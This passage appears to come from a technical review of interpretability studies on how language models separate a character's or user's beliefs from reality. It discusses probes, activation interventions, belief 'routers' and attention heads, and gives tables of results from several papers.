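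In a subtler version, the prompt included no opinion from Alice about the text, only a description of her as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, although they differed from the other half only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

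The models in these experiments are now old, and the results don't show that they failed to represent the correct answer. When the researchers plotted the activations, the largest groups followed Alice's opinion, but each group divided further according to the review. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all the experiments. The researchers also made Alice hard to ignore by telling the model that she was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. A model further trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when Alice's opinion was more emphatic.

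The probes may not even be detecting an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the word "positive" or "negative" appears in both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer. A probe that detects only whether the two words match would give the same results.

### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained separate probes for what a character believes and what is true. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed the story with a plain statement about the milk and labeled it for whether Noor believes it and whether it is true.

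| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

If the four rows are equally common, a probe that detects only the facts or only Noor's view scores 50% on the other. The researchers trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads accurately predicted what was true in the story. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's view, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they exceeded 80%. Some heads carried both kinds of information clearly enough for a single probe to sort statements into the four rows. This is much better evidence that the model represents the two views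 separately than one accuracy score would be.

The statement in each row is a plain assertion with no attitude verb, so the model has to infer what Noor thinks from what she saw. A probe that succeeds here may still fail on "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", where the text states the belief. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best heads from a large number and did not control for probes that learn accidental patterns.

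Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added such controls and extended the work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. A probe on their largest model has up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, enough to fit many accidental patterns, so they also trained probes on the same stories with shuffled labels. Those probes scored at chance on new stories. When they compressed the activations to far fewer numbers before training, the probes kept most of their accuracy. Probes could usually read the true state of the milk from the first layers, but Noor's view only from the middle ones. Her view was clearer in larger models. It was also clearer in models with further training, especially among the small ones.

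The researchers then changed the prompt in four ways without changing the correct labels. They added ten random tokens to the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement was about the end of the story, or inserted Noor's initial belief into the story, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk". They expected the first two changes to hurt and the last two to help. An early version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that the representations were sensitive even to changes that should have helped. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this sensitivity mainly affected the representation of the character's view, while the representation of an all-knowing observer's view was fairly stable.

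A probe might fail on a new prompt because the model no longer represents Noor's view or because it represents that view in a different direction. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a probe for Noor's beliefs will work once the wording changes. Models' answers also vary when only the expression of belief changes, as in Nguyen and Salim's experiments with "suppose", "vaguely remember" and other expressions, so findings about a model's activations for one verb may not hold for another.

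### True in the world or true in the text

An attribution is part of the context in which a model processes p, so it matters whether context changes a truth probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied pairs of statements in which one bears on the other. For example, a text about a picture might say that "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, then that "The children are wet" is correct. The researchers compared the probe's output for the second statement when the text called the first correct, called it incorrect or left it out.

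The researchers used two kinds of claim. One kind came from school science questions, which a model may be able to answer from memory. The other described pictures that the model had no access to. The table gives the average probabilities from logistic-regression probes on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers trained these probes without any first statement.

| What the text says about the first statement | Science: second statement follows | Science: second statement conflicts | Pictures: second statement follows | Pictures: second statement conflicts |
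|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| It is incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probe's training data contained no related statements, but its output changed in the right direction when the text affirmed one. A "truth direction" therefore reflects both the model's stored knowledge of the world and the text so far.

The second row is more troubling. In the science questions, calling a supporting statement incorrect still raised the probability of the conclusion from 0.50 to 0.59. The model may have relied on information from its training that the statement was true. It had no such information about the pictures, yet calling a supporting statement incorrect there raised the probability even more than calling it correct did. Schouten and colleagues attribute this to a known flaw in the picture data that lets a classifier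 guess the relation between two statements from the second one alone.

Irrelevant text also had large effects. For the science probe in the table, replacing the first statement with random characters moved the output about as far, on average, as the statement itself did. Training the probe on texts that included first statements cut this to roughly half. So a change in a probe's output after "Alice claims that" is weak evidence that the model has understood the attribution, unless the researcher shows that an unrelated phrase has a smaller effect.

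Newer work also suggests that truth probes partly follow the conversation. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models false facts, either in a prompt or through further training, and applied truth probes to questions about them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes' output agreed strongly with the false facts in both cases. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs reduced this agreement more when the false fact came from the prompt than when it came from training. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to a model's first answer and left it unchanged while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. The probe may therefore partly show which answer the model has settled on, which a user's opinion can change even when the facts stay the same.

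### Which verbs have researchers tested?

The studies cover few of the ways in which people attribute claims.

| Study | Relevant wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | "thinks" | Before the answer, which the probe then classifies |
| Zhu and colleagues | No attitude verb | The probe classifies a plain statement after a story |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | "believes", in one of the four changes | In the story, not in the statement that the probe classifies |
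| Schouten and colleagues | "is correct", "is incorrect" | With each statement; the data mention no specific people |
| *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* | "believes", "thinks", "reckons", "is convinced" | In short texts that also give the facts; "knows" appears only in questions about one person's view of another's belief |

None of these five studies covers the verbs "claims", "says" or "doubts", or evidential markers such as "reportedly". None compares "knows p" with "believes p" while keeping everything else the same, although that comparison would separate the truth of p from the truth of the whole sentence.

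*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though they worked better with "and". A probe can therefore still work when a claim is part of a longer sentence. But "Alice believes that p" can be true when p is false, unlike "p and q", so success with "and" doesn't settle what the probe would detect in a sentence with "believes".

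Role-play comes closer to attribution. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to models playing characters. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish claims that people of a past era believed from other false claims. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so moving an activation along one would hardly change the reading on the other. We would expect this if the model represents "these people hold p" separately from "p is true". The truth probe worked nearly as well on ordinary statements in a chat as a probe could be expected to, so the change of format wasn't a serious obstacle. However, the researchers warn that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Also, a character who asserts p doesn't attribute the belief to anyone, as a narrator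 does by saying that the character believes p.

### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose that a model's activations contained just two numbers, $o$ for Alice's opinion and $t$ for the truth of p, and that the model answered "Does Alice believe that p?" by calculating

$$\text{score for "Yes"} = 5 \times o + 0 \times t$$

A probe could read $t$ perfectly even though changing $t$ would never affect the answer. Real models contain thousands of numbers, and much of what a probe can read from them may be a by-product of other calculations or serve another task.

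*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares the features, or patterns of activation, that contribute to a probe's output with those that contribute to the model's output. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped none of the model's outputs, while removing features that mattered only to the model's output flipped all of them. This held for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The truthfulness result is the least informative, because that probe was only 55.2% accurate and few features mattered only to it.

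Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their two models used the information the probes had found. They pushed the models' activations along different directions while the models answered questions about what characters such as Noor believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and when the model had to get both versions of a story right.

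| Direction of the push | Mistral: true / false / both | DeepSeek: true / false / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Towards "the character holds it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Towards "the character holds it, but it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The direction for the character's view had little effect on its own, although a probe could read that view from some heads with more than 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about the facts outweighed it, so the result doesn't prove that the models ignore the character's view. The combined direction had a much larger effect. In Mistral, the share of stories with both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, which a shift towards one answer can't easily explain. In DeepSeek, accuracy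 on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy on true ones fell, and the share with both right barely changed. The intervention may simply have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

The evidence that models use truth directions is better for plain statements. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the first statement of a pair towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probability the probe gave to a statement that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. They measured this with the same probe direction, not the model's written answers. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that pushing activations along their probes' directions reliably changed what large models did afterwards. Neither result shows which direction a model uses when p comes with an attribution. *Belief-reality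 separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that a probe on one model separated belief from reality perfectly, but without an intervention, even perfect separation can't show which direction the model uses.

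## Where does a model separate what someone believes from what is so?

Researchers have also looked for the separation between belief and reality by changing a model's activations and observing how its answers change. Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.", a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". To do this, it has to keep track of both colours and choose between them according to whether the prompt is about Anna's belief or reality.

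*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, July 2026) traces these two jobs to different places. According to the paper, the model represents both colours the same way and chooses between them only when it reaches the question.

### Swapping a small part of the activations

Suppose a model is given one text in which Anna believes the cup is blue and another in which she believes it is red. Copying all the activations for a token from the second text into the first might change the model's answer to "red", but it wouldn't show which part of the activations mattered. The researchers therefore used Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for a small part of the activations that is enough to change the answer.

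Let $h$ be the activations for one token in the first text and $h_{\text{donor}}$ the activations in the second. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. Here the directions are at right angles to one another and form the columns of a matrix $R$. The swap replaces only what lies along them:

$$h' = h + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

If activations had only three numbers, $h$ might be (2, 5, 1) and the donor (7, 3, 4). If $R$ contained just the first axis, the swap would produce (7, 5, 1). The search leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $R$ until the swap makes the donor's answer as likely as possible. The researchers' subspaces had about eight directions out of thousands.

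A search like this can also find a swap that works through a part of the activations the model doesn't normally use. To guard against this, the researchers tested each subspace on new texts and compared it with random directions. They also put the sentences about Anna and reality in random order, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Models not trained to follow instructions first saw a few worked examples, worded differently from the test.

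### One slot for both colours

The researchers trained a subspace to change the answer about Anna's belief, then applied it to the question about reality. The swap worked nearly as well there, though it should have had little effect if the model stored believed colours in a special format. The transfer score below is a subspace's effect on the other question as a share of its effect on the question it was trained for, averaged over both directions.

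| Model | Correct about Anna's belief before any swap (%) | Correct about reality before any swap (%) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90 | 97 | 0.87 |

The result held at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It also held in the 14-billion-parameter version when the texts described materials instead of colours. The researchers call this subspace a value slot because it holds the value (blue or red) without marking it as believed or real.

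This is less surprising than the name suggests. "Red" names the same colour no matter who believes the cup is red, so directions that represent colour should affect both answers. The paper is also unclear about where the swap takes place. The methods describe a swap at the token where the model answers, while the results describe one at the token that carries the value. A swap just before the answer could change whichever colour the model was about to give. The finding is evidence against a separate format for believed colours, but it doesn't show how the model chooses between two colours in the same format.

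### A switch at the question

To study the choice, the researchers took donor texts about a different object in a different colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green", and copied a few directions from them into the last token of a question about Anna's cup. If the question was just "The cup is", the models usually answered with the real colour, red. The answer after the swap shows what the copied directions contained.

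| What the copied part contains | Expected answer to "The cup is" |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Red |
| The donor's colour | Green |
| The choice of the belief frame | Blue |

The answer changed to "blue" in 100% of cases and never to "green". Donor texts about reality had the opposite effect, changing "blue" to "red" when the models would otherwise have reported Anna's belief. The result was the same in the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The researchers use the term "router" for the directions that select a frame.

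Belief and reality seem to have separate routers. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it had at most 16% of the correct router's effect in the main tests and at most 28% in any test. They had set a limit of 30% before testing Mistral and OLMo. The two routers' directions were also nearly at right angles. A single number that was high for belief and low for reality would not produce this pattern.

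The best evidence that models use the routers comes from removing them from ordinary runs, without a donor text:

$$h' = h - RR^{\top}h$$

In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to 0%, and accuracy about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to 0% for belief and from 77% to 2% for reality. The models mostly switched to the colour from the other frame. Removing random directions, or the router for the wrong position, had little effect.

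In one control, copying the belief frame into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, the test couldn't distinguish the router from random directions. The researchers trace the problem to donor texts that put the activations slightly outside their usual range. The removal test avoids that problem because it copies nothing, but they ran it on only two models. Results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also depended on the sample of texts, with only one of five samples passing the accuracy checks for both questions, compared with all five in the 14-billion version.

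### Why a probe can still read the frame from the colour word

The study's probe results seem inconsistent with the slot. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at a colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, in every layer from 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance.

The two results are compatible if the activations at the colour word contain separate parts:

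$$h = h_{\text{colour}} + h_{\text{frame}} + h_{\text{other}}$$

The swap changes either answer because it replaces $h_{\text{colour}}$. The probe can use any of the thousands of numbers, and it reads $h_{\text{frame}}$ instead. It already scores 100% in layer 1, so it may be detecting little more than nearby words such as "believes" or "in reality".

The model might still need that information. To answer a question about Anna, it has to distinguish the word "blue" in her sentence from the word "red" in the other. The router could do this by matching the requested frame with a mark at the colour word. Nobody has removed the mark to see whether the answers change. So the experiments locate the *choice* between belief and reality at the question, but they don't rule out that the model keeps a useful distinction before then.

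### Belief, paintings and yesterday

A router that selects Anna's belief might be specific to beliefs, or it might select any context other than reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* with beliefs, pictures ("In the painting, the cup is green"), past times and hypothetical situations. They trained a subspace on one kind of context and applied it to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect in the original context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The models therefore handle beliefs partly with a mechanism that they also use for the other contexts.

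Belief and reality have different routers, but Steele and colleagues say that nobody knows whether two contexts other than reality, such as a belief and a painting, also have different routers. In one comparison, the routers for what someone "used to believe" and what he believes now each controlled only their own answer, although both kinds of belief used the same slot. This suggests that models can distinguish between two contexts other than reality.

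Reported speech was among the nine contexts. Probes could recover the reported colour above chance when the wording varied, and a capable model answered correctly about what someone "once said". But the researchers give no swap results for reported speech alone, so they haven't shown that a model uses the same router for "says" as for "believes".

Models had more trouble with hedged beliefs. After a text such as "X might believe the cup is blue", they put between 40% and 96% of the probability on the actual colour. They seem to have merged what someone might believe with what is true. Dropping "might" from an attribution in a summary would be a similar mistake.

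Steele and colleagues also found that changing the colour a model reports doesn't always change what it infers from that colour. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained on the colour changed the reported colour every time but never changed who got the object. Intervening on a subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where intervening on the colour subspace changed the recipient in 49% of cases. A correct answer about a belief is therefore weak evidence that the model will also reason correctly from that belief.

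### How a model finds the right entry in a story

After choosing a frame, a model still has to find the right value in the text. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this for short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

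1. The model marks Bob and the bottle as the first character and object, and Carla and the cup as the second.
2. It copies these marks to the drinks, so that "coffee" carries the marks of the second character and the second object.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the marks at "coffee" and retrieves the information that the answer is the second drink.
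4. The model uses this information to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The mark beside the stored information works like an address, and the copy of that mark at the question works like a pointer to that address.

The evidence for the last step comes from an experiment that copied the activations for the prompt's last token from one run into another. The copied activations came from a story with other drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so its answer was the *first* drink, tea. When the researchers copied them after layer 56, the original run's answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then those activations contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither question. At that stage the activations must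 have contained the position of the answer rather than the word.

When the text includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model performs another lookback. It seems to use this lookback to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows, although the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the lookback retrieves.

The cup study connects this with beliefs that a text states outright. In another test, two people paint a cup different colours, and a character called Carol sees only one of them, so the model has to infer what she believes. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed 99% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B. When the text stated her belief directly, adding a sentence about what she saw changed no answers in Qwen and 5% in Mistral. Yet a subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with transfer of 0.74 to 0.97 in models without instruction training.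 So the model probably uses a lookback for inferred beliefs and takes stated ones directly from the text, but it represents both in much the same subspace.

The router might be the pointer that starts the search. Steele and colleagues describe lookbacks and the router as two stages of one mechanism, but *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* notes that the experiments can't establish that the router is a pointer, because they changed the activations at the question without testing how attention used them.

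Prakash and colleagues asked only what characters believed, not what was true. In their main stories, a character may not know what a container holds, but nobody is wrong about it. So although lookbacks explain how a model finds Carla's drink, those stories can't show how it separates a false belief from the truth.

### When the truth is in memory

In the text about Anna, "reality" means only what is written in the second sentence. The model learned nothing about this cup in training, so it can answer both questions by finding the right sentence. But when a user writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, her belief is in the prompt, while the correct capital has to come from what the model learned in training.

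Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, studied this conflict. Mechanist is an AI system that proposes hypotheses about other models, runs experiments and checks the results, while people set its goals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 powered its agents in this study, which used questions of three types:

| Question type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Where is the 2026 World Cup final? | New Jersey |
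| "Personal belief" | James believes it is in Los Angeles. In reality, where is it? | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles. Where does James think it is? | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" is a confusing label because the question is about a fact, not anyone's belief. The label is based on the assumption that the model answers from its own belief about the world. A clearer name is "the factual question after a conflicting belief".

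The study's appendix gives these error rates. For the open models, Mechanist compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Model | World knowledge (%) | Fact after a conflicting belief (%) | Attributed belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 11.9 | 14.8 | 53.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.5 | 21.4 | 16.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4.0 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
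| OLMo-1B | 7.0 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 5.7 | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.6 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 |

James's belief almost never affected the closed models' factual answers, but the models often gave the fact when asked about his belief. Task confusion would produce errors in this direction. The rates are hard to reconcile with KaBLE, though, where the newer models nearly always confirmed false beliefs held by James or Mary. Mechanist tested the closed models only on facts they had answered correctly, using what it calls multiple-choice stress tests, and gives few other details. Qwen2.5-1.5B's near-perfect score under the other format suggests that the format strongly affects the results. The table is therefore poor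 evidence that GPT-5.4 tracks beliefs worse than a very small model does.

The factual scores have a different problem. Pythia-2.8B made fewer factual errors after reading a false belief (0.6%) than without one (4.0%), and so did OLMo-7B and the two larger Qwen models. Reading a wrong answer shouldn't improve a model's knowledge, but it can help on this test because the wrong option is always what James believes. A model can succeed by choosing whatever he doesn't believe. Writers rarely follow "James believes p. In reality," with p, and a model could learn this pattern without checking any fact.

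### The heads in Pythia-1B

Mechanist next looked for attention heads that the model needed for one kind of question. For each adjustable number $\theta_i$ in the model, it measured how much a small change would affect the score $s$ of the correct answer:

$$F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

It combined these values for each head and excluded heads strongly connected to plain factual questions. It then tested the remaining heads by setting their output to zero. This is a blunter intervention than the one Nguyen and Salim tried in belief confirmation, which weakened attention to the claim.

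In Pythia-1B, attention head L4.H1, in layer 4, mattered most for attributed beliefs. Three later heads, L7.H5, L9.H1 and L12.H1, mattered for the factual question after a conflicting belief. Zeroing L4.H1 or the three later heads hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, and zeroing random heads changed little.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the fact, $F$ | Accuracy on James's belief, $B$ | $F + B - 1$ |
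|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| L4.H1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| L7.H5, L9.H1 and L12.H1 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The last column combines the two accuracies as $F + B - 1$, which equals the share of cases in which the model gets both questions about James right minus the share in which it gets both wrong. A model that always gave the same answer to both questions would score 0, because it would get exactly one right each time. The intact model's answers clearly depend on which question is asked, but without L4.H1 they hardly do.

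Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for personal and attributed beliefs. In OLMo-1B, one early head mattered for questions about attributed beliefs, and three later heads mattered for questions about the facts. In larger models, the factual questions depended on more heads. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, they depended on a group of 25.

### Belief heads, or copying and recall?

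A simpler explanation needs no representation of belief as such. L4.H1 may help the model copy "Los Angeles" from the prompt, while the later heads recall "New Jersey" from training. Removing the copying head would then make New Jersey the more likely answer even to questions about James's belief, and removing the recalling heads would make Los Angeles more likely even for questions about reality. Both the large drops and the rise to 1.00 on James's belief fit this explanation.

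Plain factual questions pose a problem for this explanation. If the heads recalled facts, removing them should also hurt accuracy on those questions, but Mechanist counted heads as responsible for one task only if removing them reduced accuracy on world knowledge by no more than 10 points. The explanation could still hold, because removing heads can weaken recall without making the model's answers wrong. Suppose the model's scores are 5 for New Jersey and 1 for Los Angeles, and reading about James adds 3.5 to Los Angeles. New Jersey still wins, by 5 to 4.5. If removing some heads lowers New Jersey's score to 4, the model stays right when the prompt doesn't mention James (4 to 1) but becomes wrong when it does (4 to 4.5).

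The later heads might instead suppress an answer the prompt has already mentioned. This would explain why they matter so little for plain factual questions, where there is nothing to suppress, and why some models can score higher when the prompt includes a false belief than when it doesn't. Removing the heads would then lead the model to answer "Los Angeles" regardless of the question.

L4.H1 fits the simple account less well. Removing it lowered accuracy on the fact to 71%. If the head only copied Los Angeles, removing it should have brought accuracy close to the 92.5% that the model achieves when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's belief. Either other heads still promote Los Angeles, or L4.H1 also provides something the model needs to answer the factual question, such as information about the wording of the prompt.

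Copying and recall can't fully explain the model's answers. The intact model answers differently after "In reality" and "James thinks", so something must favour one candidate answer over the other. That could be a router like the one in the cup study, or just a learned link between "In reality" and answers the text hasn't given. The head removals don't show which it is, because removing either candidate leaves little to choose from under both explanations.

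Testing L4.H1 on text that attributes no belief to anyone would help show whether the head is specific to belief. If it mattered equally for "In the painting, the final is in Los Angeles", it would be a head that uses information from the prompt generally. Wang and colleagues report no such control. There is some reason to expect the head to matter equally, because Pythia-2.8B, a model from the same family, shows transfer between beliefs and other contexts.

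The study also followed Pythia-1B through its training. Accuracy on James's belief was already high after 2,000 of the 143,000 steps, whereas accuracy on the fact after a conflicting belief rose later and more gradually. As training continued, removing each set of heads disrupted its own task more. The order in which these abilities developed again fits the simpler account, because a model can learn to repeat a name from the prompt before it has learned where many things are. But it would also fit an account in which two belief mechanisms develop at different speeds.

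### Amplifying the heads

Mechanist then tried to improve the models' answers. A small classifier predicted from the activations which of the three questions the prompt contained. The system multiplied the output of the corresponding heads by a factor greater than 1, but left the model unchanged for plain factual questions. The table compares the net gain in accuracy on new facts with the gain from adding an instruction to answer according to reality or the person's belief.

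| Model | Gain from amplifying heads (points) | Gain from the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The change turned no more than 1.4% of correct answers wrong. But the classifier chose the frame for the model, so the gains show that heads can push an answer in a useful direction once something else has identified the question. The largest gain came in Pythia-410M, where the appendix reports that Mechanist found no clean set of belief heads. Useful amplification therefore evidently doesn't require a well-localised belief mechanism.

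### Stated reality and stored knowledge

The accounts are fairly compatible when a text contains both answers. Lookbacks find entries, the slot holds their values and the router selects the entry that answers the question. The Mechanist results add heads that affect the competition between a value in the prompt and one from memory. These results are consistent with a shared slot, because two values can have the same format even if different heads move them towards the answer. Steele and colleagues found no overlap between the eight late heads that contributed most to writing the real colour to the output and the eight that contributed most for the colour in the other context.

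Qwen2.5-3B's results across the studies suggest that the two problems are different. In the Mechanist test, it made no errors on facts after a conflicting belief and had a 3.1% error rate on the belief itself. In the cup study, it could not reliably keep Anna's colour apart from the real one, and worked examples only taught it to rely on the order of the sentences. If one mechanism handled both problems, we would expect more similar results. When the prompt contains only one candidate answer, a model can succeed by repeating or avoiding it, but the cup study requires it to tell two mentioned colours apart.

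| Study | Attitude verbs | Models with interventions | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | "believe", in the question | 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters | No question about it |
| *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* | "believes" and "thinks"; on one model also "reckons" and "is convinced" | 7 and 14 billion | The text |
| Steele and colleagues | Mainly "believes" | Mostly about 3 billion, some up to 24 billion | The text |
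| Wang and colleagues | "believes" and "thinks" | 410 million to 7 billion | Training |

Like the probe studies, these interventions don't compare "knows" with "believes" or test "claims" or "doubts". The models are also small by current standards, except for the two large Llama models, and the tests on those two included no questions about reality.

The most serious limit on the router results is that the text always states what is real. The text "Anna believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. In reality Melbourne is the capital" separates Anna's belief (Sydney) from what the text presents as real (Melbourne) and from what a model should have learned (Canberra). The reality router in the cup experiments could simply be taking its answer from the sentence that contains "in reality". If so, it would select Melbourne here, even in a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra.

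The router therefore can't yet explain why a model tells a user that she doesn't believe Sydney is the capital. Her message contains no competing statement about reality for a router to select. The Mechanist study does test beliefs that conflict with stored knowledge, but a model could pass its factual test without checking any fact.
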